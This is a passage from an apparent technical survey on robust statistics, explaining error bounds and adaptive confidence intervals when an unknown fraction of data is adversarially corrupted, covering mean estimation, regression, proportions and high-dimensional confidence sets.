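The ε in the bound arises because an adversary can shift a random ε fraction of the records by a small constant. When ε is small, the corrupted sample looks just like a clean sample whose true mean has moved by ε times that constant, so an accurate estimator's estimate has to move with it.

The other term arises even if the adversary only replaces records with fresh clean draws. Suppose the sample is divided into 1/ε blocks of εn records. An accurate estimator must have a variance of order d/n for some value of θ, so by the Efron–Stein inequality, the squared changes in the estimate from replacing each block in turn must add up to at least that order. Replacing an average block therefore moves the estimate by a squared distance of about εd/n, or a distance of √(εd/n).

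With a million records, d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, both terms are 0.01. Ignoring constants, the estimate could stay within 0.02 of the value it would have on clean data, even though both values are about 0.1 from θ. The median of a single variable behaves similarly.

An estimator based on work by Sitan Chen and colleagues achieves this sensitivity up to logarithmic factors, but it isn't computationally efficient. An efficient version has a sensitivity of order ε + √(ε√(d/n)), about 0.04 in the example. Iverson and colleagues leave open whether an efficient estimator can do better. The existing evidence of hardness covers only methods for recovering the average of the clean sample, which isn't necessary for estimating θ.

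### Regression and loss minimisation

Most models are trained by minimising a loss, which measures how badly the model fits each record. The gradient of the loss shows how the loss changes with each parameter, and gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters against the average gradient. Bad records can distort this average, but the filter can estimate it because it is a mean vector with one entry per parameter.

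One approach is to run a robust mean estimator on the gradients at every training step. *Sever* (2018) describes a faster approach, which trains the model in the usual way until the average gradient is nearly zero and only then filters the records by their gradients. If the filter removes more bad records than clean ones, training resumes on the cleaner data. Otherwise, the average gradient is guaranteed to be close to the clean one, so the clean gradient must also be small. If the covariance of the clean gradients is bounded for every setting of the parameters, the final clean gradient is of order √ε.

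A small gradient isn't yet an error bound for the parameters. Diakonikolas and Kane work out what else is needed for linear regression, where y = β·x + e, with inputs x, true coefficients β and independent noise e with mean zero and variance 1. For candidate coefficients w, the gradient of the squared error on one record is

2((w − β)·x − e)x

The gradient's average over clean data is 2E[xxᵀ](w − β). If the inputs vary enough in every direction, this average is small only when w is close to β, so a gradient of order √ε implies a coefficient error of order √ε. The gradient's variance contains products of four input values, so the inputs must have bounded fourth moments. The variance also grows with the distance from w to β, so the analyst starts from a rough region known to contain β and shrinks it in stages.

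*Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients* (2020) improves an earlier error bound for regression from order √ε to order ε, where ε is the fraction of corrupted data. The new bound requires ε to be below 1/(200κ³), where κ measures how heavy the tails are. Since κ is at least 1, the bound applies only when less than 0.5% of the data is corrupted.

Regression is much easier if the adversary can corrupt only the responses y and must do so without regard to the inputs. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) cites results that the best error in that case is of order σ√(d/n)/(1 − ε), where σ is the scale of the noise. The entire error shrinks toward zero as data accumulate, and corrupting half of the responses only doubles it. This model doesn't cover an attacker who reads the records before changing them.

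For classification, error bounds limit the share of clean cases that the model gets wrong. For normally distributed inputs, *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) gives the first fast method for training a linear classifier on contaminated data so that its error rate exceeds the corrupted fraction by only an arbitrarily small amount. If 1% of the data is corrupted, the classifier gets barely more than 1% of clean cases wrong.

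Deep networks don't meet the conditions behind these bounds. A small gradient implies a small parameter error only if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. A network's loss has flat directions and many separate low points, so a small clean gradient shows only that training has stopped where the loss is nearly level. The gradient covariance also need not stay bounded for every setting of the weights. Finally, the bounds require about d/ε records, which is 100 billion training examples for a network with a billion parameters at 1% corruption.

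Recent work on robust training still relies on such conditions. *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation* (2025) assumes strong convexity in its analysis of Huber contamination. *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) assumes strong convexity for every sufficiently large subset of the clean records, and also assumes that every clean record has a zero gradient at the optimum. A large network may nearly meet the zero-gradient condition by fitting all its training data, but many different sets of weights can usually do this, which strong convexity rules out.

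The filter can still be useful as a heuristic, but a guarantee for a trained network requires a different kind of argument. A defence called spectral signatures takes a late layer's representation of each training example and flags examples that lie far out along the directions of largest variance. Bahng and Zhang note that this fails when the poisoned examples distort the representation, because clean and poisoned examples then no longer separate.

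## What does it cost not to know the corrupted fraction?

Every margin of error in the last two sections contains ε, which an analyst with real data rarely knows. The formula for the median doesn't contain ε, so not knowing ε doesn't make the estimate less accurate. But the analyst needs a value for ε to turn the median's error bound into an interval, and can't get that value from the data.

### Estimates can adapt to ε

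Some robust estimators do need a value for ε. A trimmed mean, for example, needs to know how much to cut. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, remove this requirement at a small price. They start with any estimator that takes an assumed fraction β and returns a value within a known distance f(β) of θ, provided that β is at least ε. If β is too small, the output may be arbitrarily wrong. Their method has three steps:

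1. Run the estimator for a range of values of β, starting at the breakdown point and making each value about 10% smaller than the last.
2. Around each estimate, draw a ball of radius f(β).
3. Find the smallest β whose ball has a point in common with all the balls for larger β, and report such a point.

All the balls for β ≥ ε contain θ, so they intersect, and the chosen β is at most ε (apart from rounding to the grid). The reported point therefore lies in the ball for ε. Since θ lies in that ball too, the error is at most 2f(ε). Jain and colleagues prove that no rule for combining the estimates can guarantee a factor below 2. A variant that only compares pairs of estimates guarantees a factor of 3 and is easier to compute in many dimensions.

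The analyst now has an estimate nearly as accurate as if ε were known, but doesn't know how accurate that is. The chosen β is only the smallest fraction at which the estimates are consistent with one another. It may be far below ε, because an adversary can corrupt the data while keeping the estimates consistent. The procedure is a form of Lepski's method, a standard way to tune estimators when some feature of the problem is unknown. Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, point out that no equally general method exists for confidence intervals, which must also guarantee coverage.

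### Why the data can't reveal ε

If 1% of the values sit 5 units above all the others, the analyst can conclude only that at least about 1% of the data is bad, because the adversary may also have supplied some of the other 99%.

*Estimation of a Two-component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing* (Patra and Sen, 2012) shows that the data determine only the smallest corrupted fraction that could explain them. Suppose a share ε of the data comes from an unknown distribution and the rest from the clean one. We can relabel any part of the clean data as contamination that happens to look clean. This increases the corrupted fraction without changing the overall distribution.

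That minimum can be well below the true fraction, even if the analyst knows the clean distribution exactly. Suppose the clean values are standard normal and 2% of the data come from a normal distribution with the same mean and twice the standard deviation. Patra and Sen's formula gives 1% as the smallest fraction that explains the data. They construct a lower confidence bound for this minimum, but an interval for θ would need an upper bound on ε.

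*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) describes the same limit in terms of the clean share. Only the largest clean share compatible with the data can be identified. This equals the true clean share if the contaminating distribution contains no scaled-down copy of the clean one. That assumption may be reasonable for stars or gene measurements, but an adversary has no reason to satisfy it.

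Corrupted points that looked exactly like clean ones would do no harm by themselves, but the analyst may also be wrong about the clean distribution. Data that look like a clean sample with mean 0 may be a contaminated sample with a different mean.

### How much longer the interval must be

Since the data can't provide an upper limit on ε, the analyst has to assume one, the fraction cap ε_max. The simplest valid interval is the median interval with ε_max in place of ε. With a cap of 5%, its total length is 0.33 for 10,000 points and never falls below 0.26, however many points there are, even if the data are clean.

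An adaptive interval is supposed to do better. It must be valid for every ε up to the cap, but should become shorter when the data are cleaner. Luo and Gao work out how much is possible for normal data with known variance under Huber contamination. For ε_max = 0.05, they prove that the best length is of order

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε))

If ε is known, the confidence interval's width is of order 1/√n + ε. Not knowing ε makes the most difference on clean data, where the ε term vanishes but the width is still of order 1/√(log n) instead of 1/√n. Someone who has clean data but can't rule out 5% contamination therefore gets an interval nearly as wide as they would from corrupted data.

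In *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data*, Ma, Verchand and colleagues (2026) call the effect of not knowing the corrupted fraction an "exponential adaptation cost", because the sample size needed for an interval of a given length grows exponentially instead of polynomially. They find a similar effect when values are missing. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025) studies the problem for counts, *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) for regression coefficients, and *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* for many variables at once.

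Cai and Low (2004), in *An Adaptation Theory for Nonparametric Confidence Intervals*, had already developed a general theory of confidence intervals that adapt to an unknown feature of the problem, such as the smoothness of a curve. Adaptation is impossible in many of those problems, so it is notable that some is possible for a normal mean.

### How contaminated data can look clean

The lower bound comes from constructing contaminated data that look clean. Suppose that the observed values follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They might be clean. They might also have true mean r, with 5% of the points drawn from a distribution Q chosen so that

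0.95·N(r,1) + 0.05·Q = N(0,1)

Solving for the density of Q gives 20φ(x) − 19φ(x − r), where φ is the standard normal density. This function has total area 1, but it isn't a density because it is negative wherever φ(x − r)/φ(x) = exp(rx − r²/2) exceeds 20/19, which happens for any positive r when x is large enough. N(r,1) has slightly too many points in its far right tail, and a Huber adversary can't remove them because it can only add points.

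In a finite sample, the far tail is usually empty. For r = 0.01, the function becomes negative only beyond x = 5.13, and only about one standard normal value in seven million is that large. Luo and Gao therefore cut off the tail. They subtract only the part of N(r,1) to the left of r + t, scaled up so that its area is 1 again. The result is a genuine density if

tr + r²/2 ≤ log(20/19) ≈ 0.051

apart from a tiny correction for the scaling, so r can be about 0.051/t. The imitation is no longer perfect. For a single draw, the contaminated distribution differs from N(0,1) by 0.95 × P(Z > t) in total-variation distance, where Z is a standard normal value. For a sample of n draws, the difference is at most n times as large. To keep it small, the adversary needs P(Z > t) to be a small multiple of 1/n. Since a normal tail shrinks roughly like exp(−t²/2), this makes t about √(2 log n), and r is then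 of order 1/√(log n).

For a million points, t = 5.32 keeps the difference between the two kinds of sample below 0.05, and r is 0.0096. A valid 95% interval must contain r in at least 95% of contaminated samples, and therefore in at least 90% of clean ones. By symmetry, the same is true of −r. So in at least 80% of clean samples, the interval contains both r and −r, which makes it at least 0.019 long, about five times the length of the classical interval (0.0039). For 10,000 points, the same calculation gives a minimum length of 0.023. This is less than the classical 0.039, so the calculation doesn't prove that a longer interval is needed at that sample size.

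If some of the data are corrupted, the imitation becomes easier. Luo and Gao place an ε fraction of points around √(log(1/ε)) to fill in the part of the tail that caused the problem. The two explanations then match exactly, without a cut-off, so more data doesn't separate them. This produces the term 1/√(log(1/ε)). A direct calculation shows that with 1% contamination, a cap of 5% and unlimited data, two means 0.065 apart can explain the same data. If the analyst knew that ε was 1%, the distance would be 0.025.

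### An interval built from the tails

Luo and Gao's interval works because the adversary can add points but can't remove them. If θ were much larger than the bulk of the data suggests, the clean points would include more large values than the data contains. A shortage of large values therefore limits how large θ can be, and a shortage of small values limits how small it can be.

Let p(t) be the probability that a standard normal value exceeds t, and let v(t) be the value that a share 2p(t) of the sample exceeds. The upper limit for a given t is

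U(t) = v(t) − t + 2/t

and the lower limit is its mirror image, computed from the smallest values. The analyst calculates both for every t from 1.6 up to t₀, the point where p(t₀) = 1.36/√n, and keeps the smallest upper limit and the largest lower limit. For 95% coverage, this requires at least about 600 points. ε doesn't appear anywhere in the formula.

The proof of coverage has four steps:

1. As for the median interval, sampling error changes the share of the sample above any point by at most 1.36/√n, with probability 95% for all points together.
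2. U(t) is at least θ if more than a share 2p(t) of the sample lies above θ + t − 2/t.
3. Lowering a threshold from t to t − 2/t multiplies the normal tail above it by at least exp(2 − 2/t²), which is 3.38 at t = 1.6 and larger for larger t. At least 95% of draws are clean, so the true probability of exceeding θ + t − 2/t is more than 3p(t), wherever the bad points are.
4. Sampling error reduces this by at most 1.36/√n, which is no more than p(t) because t is at most t₀. More than 2p(t) is left.

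The lower limit follows by a symmetric argument. The inequality in step 1 holds at all points simultaneously, so the analyst can try every t without losing coverage.

For the length, let t_ε be the point where p(t_ε) = ε + 1.36/√n. Clean points contribute at most p(t_ε) to the share of the sample above θ + t_ε, bad points at most ε, and sampling error at most 1.36/√n. The total is at most 2p(t_ε), so v(t_ε) is no larger than θ + t_ε, and U(t_ε) is no larger than θ + 2/t_ε. The lower limit is at least θ − 2/t_ε for the same reason. The interval is therefore at most

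4/t_ε

long. The analyst doesn't know which t is t_ε, but taking the smallest upper limit and the largest lower limit makes the interval at least as short as the one for t_ε. With less contamination, t_ε lies farther out in the tail and the bound is smaller. Since t_ε grows like the square root of a logarithm, 4/t_ε has the order given by the theorem.

### What the lengths are in practice

At ε = 0, the upper bound 4/t_ε on the interval's length is about 1.8 for 10,000 points and 1.3 for a million. The interval is usually shorter on clean data. Replacing the sample quantiles in the formula with the true ones gives typical lengths of about 1.2 and 0.9, respectively.

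| Sample size | Classical interval | Median interval with ε = 0.05 | Adaptive interval, proved bound | Adaptive interval, typical length on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.33 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0039 | 0.26 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

More data narrows the interval very little. If the width is proportional to 1/√(log n), halving it takes n⁴ points instead of n, or 10¹⁶ instead of 10,000. The bound 4/t_ε halves sooner, at about 75 billion points, because t₀ is still well below √(log n) at these sample sizes. Halving the classical interval takes only four times as many points.

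The table also shows that the adaptive interval, which was meant to improve on the median interval with the cap plugged in, is much longer. On clean data, it would become shorter only at about 10⁴⁸ points. The theorem is about orders of magnitude and treats 0.05 as a constant, so it doesn't distinguish a length of 0.26 from a length of 1. An analyst with a 5% cap and normal data should use the median interval or report the overlap of the two. Both intervals rely on the same inequality, so the overlap still has 95% coverage.

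For a million clean points and a cap of 5%, the shortest possible valid interval has a typical length between 0.019 and 0.26. Not knowing ε makes it at least five times as long as the classical interval, but less than the 340 times one might infer from the proved bound of 1.3.

### The connection with hypothesis testing

The lower bound relied on two explanations that no one can tell apart, so it is a statement about hypothesis tests. Luo and Gao show that the original problem and the testing problem are equivalent. Their null hypothesis is that the mean is θ and up to 5% of the data may be corrupted. The alternative is that the mean is θ − r and only a fraction ε is corrupted. The hypotheses differ in both the mean and the permitted contamination, a combination that Luo and Gao believe nobody had studied before.

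A good interval can be built from a test that counts the points more than t above θ − r. Under the alternative, the expected share of such points is at most p(t) + ε. Under the null hypothesis, it is at least 0.95 × p(t − r), because the clean points are centred higher. The second number is clearly larger only if moving the threshold by r multiplies the normal tail by a constant factor, which r = 2/t achieves. The set of all θ that no such test rejects, in either direction, is essentially the interval built from the tails.

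A good interval also gives a good test, which rejects θ whenever the interval excludes it. Suppose that the interval misses the true mean with probability at most α, and that at contamination ε it is longer than r with probability at most α. Then the test wrongly rejects θ with probability at most α. If the true mean is θ − r, the test wrongly accepts θ with probability at most 2α, because an interval that contains θ must either miss θ − r or contain both values. The two error rates therefore sum to at most 3α. But if the adversary can make samples with mean θ and samples with mean θ − r differ by at most α, the error rates of any test sum to at least 1 − α. When α is below 1/4, 3α is less than 1 − α, so no valid interval can be that short.

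Robins and van der Vaart (2006) used this line of argument before this problem was studied. Their paper, *Adaptive Nonparametric Confidence Sets*, related the size of adaptive confidence sets to how well tests can separate hypotheses in models with infinitely many parameters. The argument also explains why not knowing the corrupted fraction makes intervals wider without making estimates less accurate. An estimate only has to be close to θ, while an interval has to rule out every other value that could have produced the data.

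### Why the shape of the tails matters

When the corrupted fraction ε is unknown, whether the interval shrinks at all depends on the shape of the clean distribution, which has little effect on the order of the interval's length when ε is known.

The Laplace distribution, with density ½·exp(−|x − θ|), shows the worst case. Shifting it by r multiplies its density by at most eʳ at any point. As long as eʳ is at most 20/19, the function that was not quite a density for normal data is one here, without any cut-off. Unlimited clean Laplace data with mean 0 are therefore indistinguishable from Laplace data with mean 0.051 and 5% contamination. A valid interval must contain both 0.051 and −0.051 in at least 90% of samples, so it is at least 0.103 long. The median can be off by at most 0.054, so using the cap gives a length of 0.108 with unlimited data, and adapting to ε can shorten the interval by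 almost nothing.

Luo and Gao give the best order for several families, from heavy to light tails. The generalised Gaussian has density proportional to exp(−|x|^β), which is Laplace for β = 1 and normal in shape for β = 2. The mollifier has density proportional to exp(−1/(1 − x²)^β) between −1 and 1, falling very smoothly to zero at both ends. The Bates distribution is the average of k independent uniform values. In the table, L is 1/log n + 1/log(1/ε), and the last column omits constants.

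| Clean distribution | Order of the best adaptive length | A million clean points |
|---|---|---|
| t distribution, any fixed degrees of freedom | constant | does not shrink |
| Generalised Gaussian, β ≤ 1 (includes Laplace) | constant | does not shrink |
| Normal | L^(1/2) | 0.27 |
| Generalised Gaussian, β > 1 | L^((β−1)/β) | 0.14 for β = 4 |
| Mollifier | L^((β+1)/β) | 0.005 for β = 1 |
| Bates | (1/n + ε)^(1/k) | 0.01 for k = 3 |

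When ε is known, the order is 1/√n + ε for all of these except generalised Gaussians with β ≤ 1/2 and Bates distributions with k = 1 or 2. These exceptions have corners or jumps that change the usual rate.

Light tails help because even a small shift is visible in them. A shifted normal distribution puts many times more points in its far tail than the original does, which is more than 5% contamination can explain. A shifted Bates distribution puts points where the original has none. With Laplace or heavier tails, a small shift changes the density by only a few percent everywhere, and the adversary can corrupt enough points to hide that change.

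The gain from adapting is fragile in practice because it depends on the tails of the clean distribution, which analysts know least about. For a t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, Luo and Gao find that the interval's length includes a term of order 1/√ν that never shrinks. With 100 degrees of freedom, this distribution is hard to tell from a normal one in a sample of a few thousand points, yet the term is of order 0.1. Someone who assumes normal tails and reports a shorter interval is relying on an assumption that the data can't confirm.

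### The fraction cap

The cap determines most of the length. For a general ε_max up to 0.05, Luo and Gao prove that the best order for normal data is

1/√n + ε_max/√(log(nε_max² + e)) + ε_max/√(log(ε_max/ε + e))

where e is 2.718. Both contamination terms are proportional to ε_max. This matches the lower-bound construction, where the possible shift was about log(1/(1 − ε_max))/t, or roughly ε_max/t. The logarithms are the only gain from adapting.

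With a million clean points and a 5% cap on the corrupted fraction, the adaptive interval has length 0.019, ignoring constants. An interval that treats the cap as the true fraction has length 0.051, about 2.7 times as long. Lowering the cap to 1% shortens the adaptive interval by a further factor of 3.3, to 0.006. An analyst who can justify a lower cap, for instance by checking where the records came from, gains at least as much as one who switches to the best adaptive method.

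For some caps ε_max, not knowing ε doesn't change the order of the interval's width. If ε_max is about 1/√n, which is 1% for 10,000 points or 0.1% for a million, the median interval computed with ε_max in place of ε has width of order 1/√n. The order is also unchanged if ε_max is within a constant factor of the true ε, so the analyst only needs to know the fraction's order of magnitude.

Luo and Gao also allow higher caps, up to 49%, with the same logarithmic order, by adjusting the constants in their interval and intersecting it with a fixed range around the median. No single interval can work beyond one half, because the bad points could form a convincing clean sample. Whatever the cap, the guarantee is void if the true fraction exceeds it, and no diagnostic can rule this out because ε can't be bounded from the data.

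### Adversaries who can remove data

The gain from adapting also depends on the adversary being unable to remove points. An adversary limited to a total-variation ball can remove points from the tail that would reveal the shift. With a 5% budget, this adversary can turn N(0.125, 1) into exactly N(0,1), because the total-variation distance between them is 0.05. A valid interval must then contain both 0.125 and −0.125 in at least 90% of clean samples, however many points there are, so it is at least 0.25 long. The length of the median interval that uses the cap approaches 0.257. Luo and Gao conclude that the best adaptive length is constant in this model, so the analyst may as well use the cap. The same is true for a replacement adversary with a slightly larger budget, because it can imitate this one.

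Against such an adversary, Luo and Gao's interval can lose its coverage as well as being longer than necessary. Suppose someone takes the highest 1% of a million clean normal values and moves them to the middle of the sample. The value that 0.27% of the sample exceeds falls from 2.78 to about 2.24 above θ. At t = 3.0, the upper limit relative to θ is then 2.24 − 3.0 + 0.67, or about −0.1, so the interval misses θ almost every time. The edited sample has no outliers, and the bad fraction is well under the 5% cap. An adaptive interval of this kind suits data that outsiders can only add to. If they can also delete or overwrite records, the median interval with a fixed cap is the safer choice.

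### Unknown variance

So far, the analyst has known the standard deviation σ of the clean data. Luo and Gao show that if neither ε nor σ is known, the best length of an adaptive interval is proportional to σ and doesn't shrink with more data, even if the analyst knows σ to within a factor of two. This is true even though robust estimates of σ have a relative error of order 1/√n + ε, far smaller than the width of an adaptive interval when σ is known.

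The adversary can now explain the data with a clean distribution that is both shifted and slightly narrower. A narrower normal distribution has lighter tails, which removes the excess in the far tail, so no cut-off is needed. With a 5% cap on the corrupted fraction, even unlimited data cannot distinguish clean data with mean 0 and standard deviation σ from contaminated data whose clean part has mean 0.04σ and standard deviation 0.99σ, so a 1% error in σ is enough to hide the shift.

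If the analyst knows ε to within a factor of two, an interval built from the median and a robust estimate of σ has length of order σ(1/√n + ε), the same order as when σ is known.

If the data are not assumed to be normal, even estimates of the mean can fail when both σ and ε are unknown. Jain and colleagues give an example similar to the earlier one, in which a sample has many zeros and a few large values. If the large values are fake, σ is zero, and if the whole sample is clean, ε is zero. The usual error bound, of order σ√ε, is zero in both cases, so an estimator that met it would have to return two different means for the same data. Knowing a good upper limit on either σ or ε removes this problem.

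## Do dimension, computing time or extra assumptions change that cost?

In October 2026, *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* extended the one-dimensional theorem to d means at once. The setting is the same: normal data with variance 1 in every coordinate, Huber contamination, and a cap of 5%. The size of a confidence set is now its diameter, the largest distance between two of its points. The best possible diameter is of order

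1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/ε))

Dimension matters only through n/d, the number of records per variable. With a million clean records and ε unknown, the size of the confidence set is of order 0.27 for a single mean and 0.47 for 10,000 variables. The classical confidence ball grows much faster with dimension, from 0.001 to 0.1. Ignoring constants, not knowing ε therefore makes the set about 270 times as large with one variable and about 5 times as large with 10,000.

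### One bound for every direction

The optimal confidence set comes from applying the one-dimensional method in every direction. Projecting the records onto a direction u gives a contaminated normal sample with mean θ·u, and the tails of that sample give a lower limit for θ·u. This limit restricts θ to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The confidence set is the intersection of these half-spaces.

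The errors don't add up across coordinates, because the set is at most 4/t_ε wide in every direction, including along the line joining any two of its points. Here t_ε is the tail cut-off from the one-dimensional proof, recomputed with a sampling error of order √(d/n). Separate intervals for each coordinate would form a box whose diagonal is √d times the length of one interval, or 100 times with 10,000 variables.

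The limits must hold in all directions at once, and the proof includes an allowance of 300√(d/n) for this. The formula works only if that allowance is below about 0.055, which requires about 30 million records per variable. Computing the set also takes time exponential in d.

The lower bound comes from an adversary who hides a shift in one secret direction. The clean mean is r along that direction and zero in all others. The adversary places the bad points so that the combined data look almost standard normal along the secret direction and exactly standard normal in every perpendicular one. Because the analyst doesn't know the direction, the data along it can differ from standard normal by a chi-squared divergence of about d/n, instead of the 1/n allowed in one dimension. The adversary can therefore cut off the tail earlier, at about √(log(n/d)), and r is again of the order of one over the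 cut-off.

### The statistical query barrier

If the analyst knows ε, a ball around a fast robust estimate has a diameter of the optimal order. There is evidence that no fast method can produce a small confidence set when ε is unknown.

The evidence again concerns statistical query algorithms, which have access only to approximate averages of the data. Such an algorithm can submit any function with values between −1 and 1 and receives a number within a tolerance τ of the function's true average. An analyst with real data can answer such a query by averaging the function over about 1/τ² records, so a smaller tolerance corresponds to a larger sample. The number of queries is a proxy for computing time.

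*Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* proves that an adaptive set with a diameter of order 1/√m requires one of two things:

- a number of queries exponential in some power of d, or
- a tolerance so small that simulating it takes d^Ω(m) records, where Ω(m) means at least a constant times m.

Reading d^Ω(m) records takes at least that much time, so no polynomial-time method of this kind can produce a set that shrinks towards a point. Achieving the optimal diameter 1/√(log(1/ε)) requires m to be about log(1/ε), which is 4.6 for 1% contamination. With 10,000 variables, d^m is then about 10¹⁸, ignoring the constant in the exponent. The number of records needed for the half-space set is only d times a power of 1/ε, but computing the set takes exponential time.

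The proof again uses a hidden shift of size r in a secret direction. Within a distance t of zero, the adversary adds points to make the density along that direction exactly normal. Beyond t, there are only clean points, so the moments differ slightly from those of a normal distribution. The adversary corrects the first m moments by adjusting the density near zero with a polynomial. Filling in the density works if t is at most of order 1/r, and the correction is small enough if t is at least of order √m. Both conditions hold when r is about 1/√m. The shift can then be detected only from moments of order above m, as in the barrier for estimates.

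The earlier barrier appeared only when the adversary could remove clean data. Here the adversary can only add points, so this barrier comes from not knowing ε.

### A linear program that matches the barrier

A matching algorithm uses about d^m records and d^O(m) time, where O(m) means at most a constant times m:

1. Compute a pilot estimate θ̂ with a fast robust method, from a separate part of the data.
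2. For a trial fraction δ, look for weights on the other records that sum to 1, with no weight above 1/(n(1 − δ)). Such weights can leave out up to a share δ of the records.
3. Require the weighted moments up to some degree to agree, within sampling error, with those of a normal distribution centred at θ̂. The degree is the largest even number that exceeds neither log(1/δ)/9 nor m/4.
4. Find the smallest δ for which such weights exist, and report a ball around θ̂ with radius 11 divided by the square root of the degree.

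The conditions in steps 2 and 3 are linear in the weights, so a linear program can check them. If θ̂ is far from θ, no weights can satisfy the conditions with a small δ, so the ball is large enough to contain θ.

A test for a full normal distribution centred at θ̂ and scaled by 1 − δ within the data fails even on clean data if θ̂ is slightly off. The normal densities centred at θ̂ and at the true value differ by an unbounded factor in the far tail, so no δ below 1 passes. However, a small error in θ̂ hardly changes the low moments.

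The diameter is the optimal order plus a term of order 1/√m, and the barrier makes that extra term unavoidable for statistical query methods. But the constants make the algorithm far from practical. A radius below 1 needs a degree of at least 122, so m must be at least 488 and the sample must contain d⁴⁸⁸ records. An analyst with many variables will do better with a ball whose radius uses the cap in place of ε. The barrier doesn't arise for a single combination of the variables that is chosen in advance.

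### Regression with corrupted noise

Stronger assumptions about the adversary can reduce the cost of not knowing ε, and in one regression model they remove it. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* assumes that the response is a linear function of the inputs plus noise, and that an unknown fraction ε of the noise values is arbitrary. The inputs are clean, and the noise is independent of them. The best interval for one coefficient then has length of order

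1/(√n(1 − ε))

whether or not the analyst knows ε. Even with 80% of the responses corrupted, it is only about five times as long as with clean data.

To see why, suppose y = βx + z, where x is a single input distributed symmetrically about zero. At the true β, the residuals are the noise values z. Because the inputs are symmetric and independent of the noise, the sum of sign(z)·x over the records has mean zero and a spread of at most about √n, whatever the distribution of z. The analyst can therefore test any candidate β without knowing ε. If a candidate is wrong by r, the clean records shift the sum by order n(1 − ε)r, and the corrupted records cannot offset that shift on average. The test detects the error once the shift exceeds √n, which gives the length above.

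With p inputs, the analyst first removes the influence of the other inputs, using least squares for x and a robust regression for y. The interval then contains every β for which

|Σ tanh(x̃β − ỹ)·x̃| ≤ 1.5 √(log(2/α)) √(Σx̃²)

where x̃ and ỹ are what remains of x and y, and 1 − α is the coverage. The hyperbolic tangent is a smooth version of the sign, which makes the errors from the first step easier to control. For 95% coverage, the factor in front of √(Σx̃²) is 2.88, compared with the 1.96 a normal approximation would give. The guarantee requires n to be large relative to p²/(1 − ε)⁴.

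In simulations with 20 inputs, 200 or 1,000 records and up to 80% corruption, coverage stayed above 95%. When 1.96 replaced 2.88, coverage fell below 95% at high corruption. A bootstrap of the residuals from a robust fit also did surprisingly well, but its coverage tended to be too low even with few outliers, and it took 25 to 180 times as long.

On a data set of Boston house prices, ordinary least squares found 8 of 11 coefficients significant at the 5% level and the robust method found 6. After gross errors were added to about 10% of the prices, the robust method still found 4, including those for crime and the pupil–teacher ratio.

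All of this assumes that the attacker ignores the inputs. If the attacker can also corrupt the inputs in a third of the records, an analyst with unlimited data cannot distinguish a clean model with coefficient 0 from a contaminated one with coefficient 0.01. If the attacker changes only responses but can read the inputs first, the analyst cannot distinguish coefficients 0 and 0.07 at 40% corruption. In both examples the noise also has a standard deviation of 0.99 instead of 1, a difference that an analyst could rarely rule out. An attacker who reads the records before editing responses is more plausible than one who ignores the inputs, and against that attacker the width of an adaptive interval doesn't shrink to zero.

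### Proportions

Yes-or-no data have no tails where a shift could show. If 10% of a very large sample are ones and the rest zeros, the true proportion p may be 0.1 if the data are clean, or 0 if 10% of the records were corrupted. An analyst who can't rule out 10% corruption needs an interval at least 0.1 long, however many records there are.

But if every record is a 0, p must be close to 0, because a Huber adversary cannot remove genuine 1s. With 10,000 zeros, the interval from 0 to 0.0015 is valid at 95% for any ε below one half. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* therefore works out the best length for each p instead of for the worst p, and calls this local optimality.

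The upper limit holds because the expected share of ones is at least (1 − ε_max)p. With ε_max = 5% and unlimited data, p lies between 5.3% and 10.5% if 10% of the observations are ones, and between 0 and 1.05% if 1% are.

If each record is a count of successes in k trials, the count becomes nearly normal as k grows, and tails reappear. For p away from 0 and 1, the best length is of order

(1/√k)(1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε))) + 1/k

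The first term is the normal result divided by √k, and the last term reflects what remains of the yes-or-no problem. To construct the interval, the analyst adjusts a family of tests so that the accepted values of p form an interval, then inverts the tests. The same construction works for Poisson counts.

There is no such solution for a closely related network problem, in which any two nodes are linked with probability p but a fraction ε of the nodes have arbitrary links. The error in estimating p has the same order as for binomial data with as many trials as records, yet an adaptive interval cannot become shorter as ε falls. If it could, the analyst could use it to detect communities in networks where earlier work shows that detection is impossible.

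### Bad points with ordinary measurement noise

In Efron's two-groups model, a fraction ε of the objects have arbitrary true values, but the same instrument measures all of them and adds the same normal noise. An example is a sequencing experiment in which some cells are of the wrong type but the laboratory processes every cell correctly. Wang and colleagues show that the best adaptive interval for the mean θ of the correct objects has length of order

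n^(−1/4) + √ε/√L, where L is the larger of 1 and log(nε²)

when the noise variance is 1 and known. With a million clean points, the first term is 0.03, compared with 0.27 for Huber contamination. The noise blurs whatever distribution the adversary chooses, so the adversary can no longer fill in the exact shape needed to hide a large shift.

Small shifts remain easy to hide. Suppose θ is 0 and 5% of the objects have a true value of 0.05. The data then have mean 0.0025 and look almost like clean data with θ = 0.0025. Their variance is only 0.00012 higher, which is less than the standard error of the sample variance for 100 million records. At that sample size, the half-width of the classical interval is 0.0002, less than a tenth of the shift.

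The interval uses the characteristic function φ(t), which is the average of exp(itX). Normal noise multiplies this function by exp(−σ²t²/2), so an analyst who knows σ can divide the noise out. For a candidate μ, the analyst then subtracts the contribution of clean objects, assuming that they make up only half of the data. If μ is right, the remainder belongs to a genuine distribution, and after rescaling its size is at most 1:

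|2 exp(−iμt + σ²t²/2) φ(t) − 1| ≤ 1

The analyst checks this for each μ in a rough initial interval, using about log n values of t and allowing for sampling error, and keeps every μ that passes. The whole procedure takes polynomial time.

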